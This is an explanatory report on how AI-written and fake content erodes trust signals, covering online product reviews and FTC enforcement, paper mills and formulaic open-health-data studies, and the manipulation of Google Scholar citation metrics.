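The AI-detection company Pangram tested 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon bestsellers. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports that 909 were AI-written. Pangram makes money when people worry about AI text, and the article recommends the company's browser extension, but 3% is not very alarming.

In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran a different detector, ZeroGPT, on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera equipment. On Yelp, the share of reviews it flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1.5% in July 2022 to 2.3% a year later, with a spike to 3.5% in between. On Amazon, it rose from about 3% to 6%. Nearly all the flags from before ChatGPT must be false alarms, so the real increase was around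 1 percentage point on Yelp and 3 on Amazon. Nearly a quarter of the Yelp reviews were too short to test.

The Yelp and Amazon samples end in 2023 and Pangram's article is from July 2025, so the share could be much higher by now.

Someone who bought a stroller and likes it may ask ChatGPT to turn a few notes into a paragraph, so an AI-written review isn't necessarily fake. In Pangram's sample, 93% of the AI-written reviews had the "Verified Purchase" badge. Spero takes this as proof that the badge is no longer reliable, but it could just as well mean that most of the reviews came from real customers who wanted help with the writing. Refunded purchases can earn the badge too, so the figure doesn't show how many of the reviews were genuine.

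The star ratings also don't show whether the AI reviews were paid for. Of the AI-written reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human ones. Some of the five-star AI reviews could be paid praise, but happy customers may also be more willing to let a chatbot write for them. Knight and colleagues found that flagged and unflagged reviews had similar star ratings on both sites.

Articles about reviews often give a percentage of all online reviews that are fake without saying who counted them or how. Those figures aren't worth using, because nobody can observe directly which reviews are fake and the answer depends heavily on where one looks. In Zhai and Ching's dataset, an average of 18% of each product's reviews are fake, but the dataset covers only reviews that could be classified with confidence and includes sellers known to buy fake reviews. The reviews that Apple filtered out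 and that Gu and colleagues judged to be manipulated come to roughly 9% of the total, but that figure excludes manipulated reviews that Apple missed.

### What readers make of AI-written reviews

Yelp users can vote a review "useful", and Amazon users can vote one "helpful". Knight and colleagues found that reviews posted after ChatGPT's release and flagged as AI-written by the detector ZeroGPT got fewer of these votes than reviews with similar ratings, length and tone. The gap was about 0.9 votes on Yelp, where the average review has 1.3, and about 4.6 on Amazon, where the average is 6.5. Flagged reviews from before the release showed no such gap, so human writing that ZeroGPT mistakes for AI text probably isn't the cause.

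Newer reviews have had less time to collect votes, though, and weaker writers may be more likely to use ChatGPT. So the researchers also compared the same reviewers before and after ChatGPT's release, where they could match them by name and place. Yelp reviewers whose detected AI use went up got fewer "useful" votes than before. This drop appeared only among reviewers without an "Elite" badge, which Yelp gives to reviewers its staff vet every year. The matched Amazon sample was too small to show a clear result.

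To test whether readers dislike AI text itself or only the idea of it, the researchers showed 292 people Yelp reviews written by customers or rewritten by ChatGPT, and told them, truthfully or not, which kind they were reading. Customers' reviews scored about 1.5 points lower for usefulness on a seven-point scale when they were labeled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's versions scored as well as the originals when they were labeled as a customer's. But ChatGPT was rewriting real reviews, so the test provides little evidence about reviews that an LLM makes up from a product name.

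A second experiment, with 587 people, added a statement that the review came from a "verified in-person experience". This mostly removed the penalty for AI writing, which suggests that people mainly suspect AI-written reviews of being fake. However, the main analysis excluded participants who didn't believe the verification, as the researchers had planned in advance, so it left out the people for whom verification failed. In a third experiment, people rated 50 of the actual Yelp and Amazon reviews. They found the ones ZeroGPT had flagged less authentic and sincere, especially when they themselves suspected AI.

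Knight and colleagues recommend that platforms expand their badge programs. Badges that take years of good reviews to earn could help a lot, since an LLM can't produce a years-long review history. Badges that only prove a purchase would do less against fake reviews on Amazon, because the sellers behind those reviews already pay for the purchases.

### How AI summaries favor fake reviews

Since August 2023, Amazon has shown an AI-generated summary above a product's reviews. As Zhai and Ching describe it, the system picks out the keywords that reviews mention most, then classifies the reviews mentioning each one as positive or negative. A small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords does not affect the summary, whereas every review's stars count in an average rating.

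This favors fakes, because someone paid to praise a barely used kettle will probably call it sturdy and easy to clean, while a real owner may write about a lid that drips. Zhai and Ching found that five-star reviews by known fake reviewers for sellers known to buy reviews were longer and more similar to one another than authentic reviews. The fakes mentioned an average of 0.40 of Amazon's keywords each, compared with 0.21 for authentic reviews overall and 0.26 for authentic five-star reviews.

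If 20% of a product's reviews are fake, these averages imply that they account for about 32% of all keyword mentions (0.2 × 0.40 out of 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.21). Nearly all fake reviews on Amazon are positive, which makes the summary more positive. Products with signs of fake reviews got more positive summaries than others with similar ratings.

Their sales may also have benefited. After the summaries appeared, products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, fell by about 10% in sales rank. Products with poor grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of product reviews, improved by 20% on average. This is the weakest part of the paper, which is an early draft from April 2026. Products with poor grades differ in other ways and may have been growing faster anyway. RateBud also bases its grades partly on the text of reviews, so it may give products poor grades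 just because their reviews repeat one another.

People probably wrote many of the fakes in this dataset, which relies on a 2022 list of sellers who bought reviews. When LLMs write the fakes, one automated system will amplify another's output. Amazon displays the keywords it has picked, so a seller could ask an LLM for fifty reviews that mention all of them. Zhai and Ching didn't test whether that would work.

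### The US rule and the Rytr case

In August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, announced a ban on writing, buying or selling fake reviews, which took effect that October. A review counts as fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or misrepresents what happened. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, even from real customers.

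According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2024), AI tools can produce large numbers of realistic fake reviews "quickly and cheaply", and the rule covers them. The rule doesn't forbid using AI to write about a real experience, so Spero's statement that leaving an AI-generated review is illegal is too broad.

The rule targets businesses and brokers. According to FTC staff guidance, an ordinary consumer who takes money for a five-star review isn't liable, and a site that only hosts reviews has no duty to check them. Several commenters had asked for obligations on review platforms, which can see accounts and purchase histories, but the FTC considered such obligations outside the scope of the rule.

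The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If one fake review in 1,000 led to the maximum fine, the average penalty per fake would be $53, more than most sellers would want to risk. At one in 100,000, it would be 53 cents.

In September 2024, the FTC filed a complaint against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service that could generate reviews. The FTC alleged that this gave people the means to deceive shoppers. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order barred it from offering a review-writing service. The FTC dropped the order a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

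Truth in Advertising, which supported the original case, points out that Rytr could generate a detailed review from just a product name, including specifics unrelated to anything the user had typed, and argues that honest customers have no financial reason to buy a tool that writes their reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* answers that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review made with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of one. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The FTC's chairman, who had voted against the original order, had argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and paper. The agency also cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which required it to review orders that burden AI development.

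The two sides disagree about whether a tool's likely use is enough to make its seller responsible, or whether that requires proof of actual fraud and knowledge of it. The pencil comparison is not very convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent details about a product the writer has never used. But the ban probably wouldn't have prevented many fake reviews, since any general chatbot can write one.

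### Enforcement up to late 2026

The FTC used its new rule very little at first. Before December 22, 2025, it had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the case was mainly about false earnings claims. On that day, the FTC dropped the Rytr order and announced warning letters to ten companies, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. KJK (2026) gives examples from the letters, such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

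In 2026 the FTC moved on to court cases and settlements. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes an April settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as a way to make children taller. The FTC alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones.

In May the government sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that the FTC says created thousands of online listings for nonexistent repair firms. It allegedly invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. If a firm had ten real one-star reviews, forty invented five-star reviews would raise its average from 1.0 to 4.2. In some cases no technician came, and in others the company sent someone unqualified, sometimes with dangerous results.

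In October a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of selling false help to sextortion victims and using deceptive reviews (Newsroom America, 2026). In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several complaints, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews (Newsroom America, 2026).

Most of the tricks in these cases are older than LLMs. Premium Home Service had been operating since at least 2018, and businesses can pay employees or customers for praise without using AI. The cases show that the FTC will act against businesses it can identify, but not whether the rule deters a seller who recruits reviewers in a private group.

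The UK places more responsibility on platforms. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so a large platform has a reason to look for fakes even when removing them reduces its sales.

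## Publication counts and papers made from open health data

University hiring committees often start by looking at how many papers each candidate has published and where. The number has been informative because a paper used to take months of work and then had to get past an editor and a few expert reviewers.

In some countries, publications are an important route to promotion or a visa, according to Full Fact's *Paper Mills*. Paper mills sell these publications, and *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes their customers as students, scientists and physicians under pressure to advance their careers.

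### Paper mills before ChatGPT

The first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s, before chatbots could write manuscripts. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mills kept their costs down. They probably wrote from templates, changing only the technical terms. They invented experiments, reused or doctored images, and sent the same manuscript to several journals at once until one accepted it. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries, and its prices could depend on the journal's impact factor (roughly, how often other papers cite its recent articles). After buying Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers in two years and shut down 19 journals.

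Templates leave traces in a paper's wording, and Scancar and colleagues used these to look for more such papers. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper mill products, along with an equal number of presumably genuine ones. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged around 1% of papers in the early 2000s and just over 15% by the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022, so almost all of the growth came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November that year.

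A flag only means that a paper's wording resembles that of retracted papers. In tests, the model flagged 87% of mill papers and between 1% and 4% of genuine ones. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills and the model wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, about 30% of the flagged papers would be genuine. The model flagged 36% of papers from China, and its error rate could be higher for them. The genuine papers used to train and test it came mostly from Nordic countries, Taiwan and elite journals, so it's unclear how often it wrongly flags ordinary work by Chinese authors. It was also trained mainly on papers published between 2013 and 2023 and may miss older mill papers, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

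After 2022 the number of flagged papers fell slightly. Publishers may have become better at stopping paper mills, or the PubMed database may not have listed all the recent papers yet. Mills may also have switched to LLMs, whose wording the model doesn't recognize.

### One exposure, one disease, one regression

A paper mill that invents experiments can be caught if someone notices a duplicated image or an impossible result. It can avoid that risk by using real data.

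The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey that interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years and collects laboratory results from them. Its most recent round has over 700 variables, and anyone can download the data for free. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, points out that using such a respected source gives a paper instant credibility. Matt Spick, a data analyst at the University of Surrey, explained in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) that with NHANES online, paper mills no longer had to spend time acquiring data or copying images.

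In the main study of these papers, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu, Spick and colleagues found 341 papers published since 2014 that each linked one factor in NHANES to one health condition.

A paper like this is easy to make. The author picks an exposure, such as vitamin D in the blood, and a disease, such as depression, and downloads the data with free software packages. The author then runs a logistic regression, which estimates how much the odds of depression change with the level of vitamin D, and usually repeats it while adjusting for factors such as age, sex, smoking and education. The regression also gives a p-value, the chance of finding an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated. A p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. An LLM can then write up the result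 under a title such as "The association of A with B in population C", with the name of the dataset at the end.

Writing another paper takes only a new exposure or condition. The 341 papers covered 169 exposures and 138 conditions, which could be combined into over 23,000 pairs. Testing every pair would produce about 1,170 p-values below 0.05 even if none of the exposures were related to any of the conditions.

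Suchak and colleagues also object to studying single factors in conditions that have many causes. Most of the papers adjusted for a few other variables, but depression can depend on how income, diet, illness and sleep affect one another, and studying one blood marker reveals little about those interactions.

Of the 341 papers, 25 are from the seven years up to 2020, 11 from 2021, 33 from 2022, 82 from 2023, and 190 from 2024 up to October 9, a pace of about 245 a year. The annual count was roughly tripling from 2021 onward, and it first tripled in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. LLMs may have helped sustain the growth, since tripling gets harder as the numbers get larger, but there is no break in the trend when they arrived.

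Only 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 had a primary author at a Chinese institution, compared with 292 of the 316 since then. Suchak and colleagues suggest that the shift could reflect career incentives in China, or a few small groups that each produce many papers.

### Picking the years

An author whose result isn't significant can try again with different years of data. NHANES completed ten two-year rounds between 1999 and 2018, so the author can choose from 55 unbroken periods. Limiting the analysis to women or to people over 60 adds more options.

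Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts. Ten used only some of the available years. Two papers studied the score's link to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, though both could have used data from 1999 to 2020. The median across all 341 papers was four years of data.

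Leaving out years can be reasonable, for example if some rounds of the survey didn't include an important question. But without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the authors chose the period before or after seeing the results.

### How many depression findings survive correction

Someone who tests 20 variables unrelated to depression has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant predictor at the 0.05 level, assuming the tests are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Researchers who run many tests are therefore supposed to use a stricter threshold.

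A common way to set the limit for p-values is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep false findings to an average of 5% of those accepted. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and with *m* tests the limit for the *k*th p-value is 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The largest p-value that is within its limit passes, and so do all the smaller ones. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method is stricter because it is designed to work however the tests are related. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 2.08 for four tests.

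| p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.006 |
| 0.020 | 0.0250 | 0.012 |
| 0.030 | 0.0375 | 0.018 |
| 0.040 | 0.0500 | 0.024 |

Each of these four results would be significant in a paper of its own. As a group, all four pass the first method, but only the one with the smallest p-value passes the second.

Depression was the most common condition in the NHANES papers. Twenty-eight studies each reported a significant association with it, either new or already reported, and none corrected for multiple testing. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, after which only 13 remained significant. The association with muscle mass, for example, had a p-value of 0.008, which would normally count as significant. But when the results were ranked by p-value, it tied for 14th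 and 15th place, where the threshold was about 0.007.

The result depends heavily on the correction method. All 28 would survive the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, because the largest p-value is 0.044 and the last limit is 0.05. But this counts only published tests. If researchers had also run 28 other tests on depression and found nothing significant, 15 would survive. With hundreds of variables available, 28 unpublished tests seems like a low guess. Nobody knows the real number, so "about half" is a reasonable but imprecise estimate of how many findings hold up.

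Statistical correction deals only with chance, and an association can be real but misleading. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vitamin D and depression. One careful NHANES study found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. Three simpler papers using the same survey reported a link. Those three had 30 citations in total on Google Scholar, while the careful study had 2. Anyone who judged the evidence by the number of papers or citations would get the wrong answer.

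### The same paper six times

Authors who use the same template on the same data sometimes produce the same paper. Maupin and colleagues searched NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 and found 411 redundant ones, meaning that each shared its exposure, outcome and population with at least one other. For example, six papers in one year linked the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle, to chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

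Maupin and colleagues think the only plausible explanation for this surge is that seemingly unconnected authors bought their papers from the same source. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills from newcomers using AI in a field they don't know well.

Coincidence could explain more of the surge in redundant papers than they allow. If authors pick from a fixed list of pairs, twice as many papers will produce about four times as many accidental matches. Single-factor papers in the search by Suchak and colleagues grew about sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, which could make accidental matches around 50 times as common, but redundant papers increased only 17-fold. Authors often submitted matching papers at nearly the same time, which is more suspicious, although a fashionable new health score could also cause that.

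### From one survey to nine datasets

Drug safety studies have multiplied in a similar way. The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) is a US database of 31.8 million reports from doctors, patients and others about possible side effects. Researchers can check whether people report a side effect unusually often for one drug. Retraction Watch reports that about 100 such studies came out in 2021 and 600 in 2024.

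These studies can be useful. One found a possible link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer. Later research supported the link, and the drug's label changed. But reporting is voluntary and may increase when a drug is in the news, so the data can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. One paper listed pulmonary hypertension as a possible side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. The pharmacologist Charles Khouri, who studies these papers, worries that false warnings will lead patients to stop taking drugs they need. He also notes that journals can rarely retract such papers for fraud "because there is no fraud".

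By July 2025, Spick and others had identified five databases, including FAERS, with unusual growth in the number of papers using them. The next version of that work, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), covers 36 health datasets. It counts the papers that mention each dataset in the title or abstract and compares the counts with a forecast that assumes the earlier trend continued.

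The researchers used a forecasting method called ARIMA, which predicts each year's change in the number of papers from the previous year's change and the error in its previous prediction. They fitted it to counts from 2014 to 2022 and forecast the counts through 2025. They flagged nine datasets, including NHANES, FAERS, UK Biobank and the Global Burden of Disease Study, because their 2025 counts were above the forecast's 95% range. These nine datasets had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, so the excess was 11,577 papers, about half of that year's total.

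The excess over the forecast is too large for the forecasting method to explain much of it. A forecast like this tends to extend growth in a straight line, so if papers on a dataset grow by a steady percentage each year, their number will exceed the forecast even if nothing is wrong. For comparison, the researchers tracked papers that mention genomics, which grew by 40% over the same three years. At that rate, the nine datasets would have had about 10,700 papers in 2025, even fewer than the forecast.

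It's harder to say how many of the 11,577 extra papers are bad. UK Biobank released new data during this period, which is a good reason to write more papers. Output also grew outside China. Papers using TriNetX, a network of hospital records, increased more than sixfold in the United States, where many came from medical schools.

Titles became more alike. For CDC WONDER, a set of US public health databases, the share of titles with the word "trends" rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The share of NHANES papers with "NHANES" in the title rose from about 22% to 43%. The NHANES change makes the earlier count of 341 papers slightly less reliable, because that search required "NHANES" in the title and would have found more papers in later years even if authors had only changed how they wrote titles.

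These papers may affect doctors through systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns that searches for such reviews will now bring in many of these papers, and recommends treating formulaic titles and implausibly large effects as warning signs.

### How much of this AI caused

None of these studies observed anyone using an LLM to produce a paper. Their evidence of LLM use is that the number of papers grew after ChatGPT's release and that the papers look alike. But authors can write similar papers without an LLM by copying one another, and most of the CDC WONDER papers used the same statistical program and workflow.

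The timing also doesn't fit a single cause neatly. NHANES and Global Burden of Disease papers broke from their trends in 2023, FAERS papers in 2024, and CDC WONDER and TriNetX papers accelerated most in 2025. Spick and colleagues think people may have discovered the datasets at different times. That fits people applying a paper template to one dataset after another, with or without AI.

There is some evidence that LLMs could have done the work. In a small test by Maupin and colleagues, papers that LLMs had reworded didn't trigger the usual warnings in a standard plagiarism checker. Richardson and Spick (2025) argue in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science* that open data, ready-made analysis software, computing power and generative AI together removed many of the steps that used to slow authors down. This seems right. AI probably increased the number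 of these papers, but career pressure and free data had already started the rise, and nobody has measured how many there would have been without AI.

### Automatic rejection and who pays for it

The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 FAERS studies in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers. It was already rejecting over 80% of those it received, and by July 2025 it couldn't keep up even with extra staff. It now refuses such studies unless it has invited them.

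Other publishers ask for more evidence. Since May 2025, Frontiers has required authors who use health datasets to confirm their results with independent data. Its pharmacology journal has rejected 739 FAERS papers since July 2024 and published 9 since updating its guidelines in 2025. PLOS, a nonprofit publisher that has long promoted open data, automatically rejects these studies unless the authors add work such as an experiment that validates the results (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025, *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets*).

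The rejection rate for papers made from open health data rose from 40% to 94% at *PLOS ONE*, PLOS's largest journal, according to its editor-in-chief. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, think that rate may be too high and worry about its effect on early-stage, exploratory research. Their concern is reasonable, because if even 10 of every 100 submissions were sound, a journal that accepts 6 would have to reject at least 4 sound ones.

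When journals ask for extra evidence, researchers who can't collect their own data are the most likely to lose out. A researcher in a poor country or at the start of a career may have a good question but no money for a survey or a lab. Extra evidence is a useful sign of quality only if it is harder to supply for weak papers, which depends on what the journal accepts. If a second open dataset is enough, a paper mill can download one. Requiring an experiment may deter the mill, but it will also deter many honest researchers.

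Some journals have milder rules. The *Journal of Global Health* requires authors to explain how they used open data. In *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, Katanoda and Goto (2026) point out that an LLM can write these explanations too. Their journal, the *Journal of Epidemiology*, does not ban open-data papers, but its editors reject many without sending them to reviewers.

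Data owners could also require more from researchers before giving them access. UK Biobank charges a fee, approves each project and publishes its research goals, so readers can check whether a paper answers the question its authors applied to study. This should make it harder to test hundreds of pairs of variables and publish only those that appear linked. But *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) checked 321 UK Biobank papers on topics common in formulaic papers and found that 25% departed substantially from their stated goals. UK Biobank may have approved some of these changes, but it doesn't publish the changes it approves. Some of its genetic results are also open to everyone, and many of the formulaic papers used those.

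### Correct mathematics for sale

The health papers are bad partly because many of their findings are false or misleading. In mathematics, though, a paper mill could sell papers with no errors, as the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca warned in October 2026. By then, AI had already helped solve the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

*A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that trains one AI system to recognize important open questions and has other AI systems try to solve them. Most attempts fail, but software can check the proofs and discard the wrong ones. The company then sells the rest to mathematicians, who publish them under their own names. If it tried 10,000 questions at $20 each and solved 2% of them, it would have 200 correct papers at a cost of $1,000 each, which is cheap if a paper helps someone get a permanent job.

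Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca asked thought this could happen within a few years, and they couldn't think of a way for journals to detect it. Reviewers check whether a proof is right and interesting, but nobody in the process checks whether the author understands it. AI-text detectors wouldn't help much, because the buyer can rewrite the paper.

These papers would be of some benefit to mathematics because they would answer questions people care about. Dolores-Cuenca's main concern is that the wrong people would get the credit, and with it jobs, promotions and grants. A publication count would no longer show who can do mathematics, even if every theorem were true.

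A paper mill has no reason to stick to important questions. It can sell anything that some journal will accept, and small variations on known theorems are probably easier to prove than major conjectures. Software can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. Mathematicians could end up with thousands of correct papers that nobody wants to read, and a hiring committee that counts papers would reward the people who bought the most.

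## Citation counts on Google Scholar

A hiring committee that doesn't trust the number of papers on a CV can look at how often other researchers have cited them. Citations should be harder to fake than papers, because somebody else has to write a paper and choose to cite the candidate's work.

Many committees get these numbers from Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for research papers. The researcher profiles that Google Scholar (2011) introduced show three metrics. The citation count is the total number of citations to a researcher's papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the papers have at least *h* citations each. The i10-index is the number of papers with at least ten citations. A researcher whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has a citation count of 81, an h-index of 4 and an i10-index of 2. A high h-index requires many cited papers,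 because a single paper can't raise it above 1.

### What Google Scholar counts

In its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, Google Scholar tells authors to upload a PDF with the title in large type on the first page, the authors' names below it and a section headed "References" at the end. Google's software should then find the paper within several weeks. Drafts and preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review) qualify, and the software extracts the references without anyone checking them.

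Suppose a researcher has written twelve papers that nobody has cited. If ten uploaded documents each cite all twelve, every paper gets ten citations. The researcher now has 120 citations, an i10-index of 12 and an h-index of 10. Two more uploads would raise the h-index to 12.

One document that cites many of a researcher's papers can add a lot to their total citation count, but it adds only one citation to each paper. Raising the h-index therefore takes many documents, which AI makes easier to produce. Citation counts give every citation the same weight, so a citation from an upload that nobody has read counts as much as one from a landmark paper. Web search has some protection against this kind of manipulation, because PageRank gives little weight to links from obscure pages.

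### Fake scientists before ChatGPT

Generated papers could inflate citation counts on Google Scholar long before LLMs. Labbé's *Ike Antkare, one of the great stars in the scientific firmament* explains how an invented computer scientist got a higher h-index than Einstein in 2010. SCIgen, a joke program from MIT that strings together computer science jargon, generated 100 papers by "Ike Antkare" that all cited one another. Google Scholar would index only papers that cited something it already listed, so each fake paper also cited one extra document whose references were real papers. A tool that used Scholar's data gave Antkare an h-index of 94, compared with 84 for Einstein.

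Anyone who opened the papers could see they were nonsense. A version of the report credited to Antkare (2010) reprints two pages of one paper, including a graph whose horizontal axis is labeled "time since 1953 (GHz)".

Two years later, a research group at the University of Granada posted six documents under another invented author's name, each citing 129 of the group's own papers. According to *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), Google Scholar indexed the documents in about a month, and the youngest members' citations rose sixfold.

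Google Scholar counted Antkare's gibberish as readily as it would count good prose, so LLMs did not create this weakness. But they can write text that a moderator or a casual reader may not recognize as fake. They can also reword a real paper so thoroughly that plagiarism software finds no match, as in the small test by Maupin and colleagues.

### Twenty papers by nobody and fifty citations for $300

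In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), the most thorough study of the problem, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues emailed over 30,000 faculty members at ten top universities to ask how they judge candidates for jobs and promotions. Most respondents consider citations, and over 60% of those who do get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. But only 574 people replied, about 2%, and people who care about citations may have been more likely to answer.

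The researchers also collected about 1.6 million Scholar profiles, starting from their own and moving outward through co-authors. They found 114 people whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a year and who had received 18 or more citations from a single paper, and they studied five of the worst. On average, 96% of these five authors' citations from their peak year were missing from Scopus, a database whose advisory board selects its journals. For similar researchers, the figure was 43%. One two-page paper listed 29 works by one of the five in its bibliography, but its main text contained only one reference.

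The team had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news that cited only one another, and credited them to a fictional scientist at a fictional university. The preprint server arXiv requires a credible institutional email address or an endorsement, so the scientist couldn't post there, but Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate published the papers. The scientist then had 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which is what 20 papers produce if each cites the other 19. On Google Scholar, the scientist ranked 36th among researchers who list fake news as an interest. Google Scholar also listed some papers that didn't exist, because the fake papers cited them.

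Authorea deleted the account and its papers after two weeks, but Scholar kept counting the citations in them. A cheat can therefore upload papers, wait for Scholar to index them and then delete them. Of the papers citing the five suspicious authors, 32% were no longer on the servers that had hosted them, though the servers' operators may have removed some of these.

The team then bought 50 citations for the fictional scientist from a website that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations cost $300 and appeared within 40 days in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. The papers also contained blocks of citations to other authors, so the seller seems to fill several orders at once.

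The purchase of citations is the study's most worrying result, because a committee that ignored preprints might still have counted them. The seller claimed to use 22 peer-reviewed journals, 14 of them indexed in Scopus. But the experiment doesn't show whether an LLM wrote the five papers, and a paper mill could have sold citations this way before ChatGPT.

The price of citations may have fallen since that experiment, in which the seller charged $500 for 100 citations in 2023. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found a WhatsApp advertisement offering 100 for $300. Cheaper text could explain the difference, but two prices are too few to establish a trend. The 2025 advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent customer whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many came from two fake journals. One article in these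 journals is dated 2015 but discusses ChatGPT, and another, about the foundations of buildings, cites ten works of literary criticism by the same author.

LLMs may also be pushing paper mills into selling citations. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a blog post from the publishers' association ALPSP, suggests that mills now sell citations to authors who no longer need to buy papers because they can write them with AI.

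### Tests on ResearchGate and in Hamburg

Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tested whether a single AI-generated paper could raise other papers' citation counts. They study the use of AI in ethical hacking, and their Google Scholar alerts kept recommending thin, nearly identical papers on the subject. They had ChatGPT write a similar paper, added citations to at least three of the suspicious ones and uploaded it to ResearchGate. The site required an author with a verified profile, but they got around this by inventing a co-author with the uploader's surname. The cited papers' counts rose within 24 hours.

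A single upload without a control is weak evidence about the upload's effect on citations, since other new papers could have cited the same work that day. The counts also seem to have been ResearchGate's, which are separate from Google Scholar's. The test is better evidence of how little ResearchGate checks uploads, because the document stated on its title page and at the end that AI had generated it for an experiment, and it was still online when Al-Sinani and Mitchell wrote about it.

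*On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026) describes a test on the Google Scholar profile of Smarsly, an engineer at Hamburg University of Technology. Another researcher drafted two papers with ChatGPT, revised them, presented them at a workshop without outside peer review and posted them online in June 2025. The first cited 50 of Smarsly's publications and the second cited 75. Google Scholar indexed each paper within three weeks. Smarsly's citation count rose by 60 after the first paper and by 86 after the second, and the increases beyond 50 and 75 came from ordinary citations. The i10-index rose from 69 to 71, but the h-index stayed at 27.

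Two documents can add at most two citations to a paper, so they could push a paper with eight or nine citations up to ten but do little for the h-index. To reach an h-index of 28, Smarsly would have needed 28 papers with at least 28 citations each. An established researcher's h-index is therefore hard to raise, while a beginner with twelve uncited papers could reach an h-index of 10 with only ten uploads that each cite all twelve. Beginners also have more to gain, because they are more likely to be looking for a permanent job.

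Smarsly's two papers were serious reviews, and there were scholarly reasons to cite this work in them. They show how quickly new references change a profile, but not that Google Scholar would have accepted junk. The fictional expert on fake news is better evidence that it would.

### Reworded papers by authors who don't exist

Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a scheme discovered in early 2026. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking Google Scholar for recent citations of her work. One of the citing papers was a reworded copy of her own preprint.

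The copy was on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier. The copy's six listed authors don't exist, though three were given the same university affiliations as O'Brien and her co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. Liebel thought the copy read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the original and change nothing else. But its reference list included many works unrelated to the subject.

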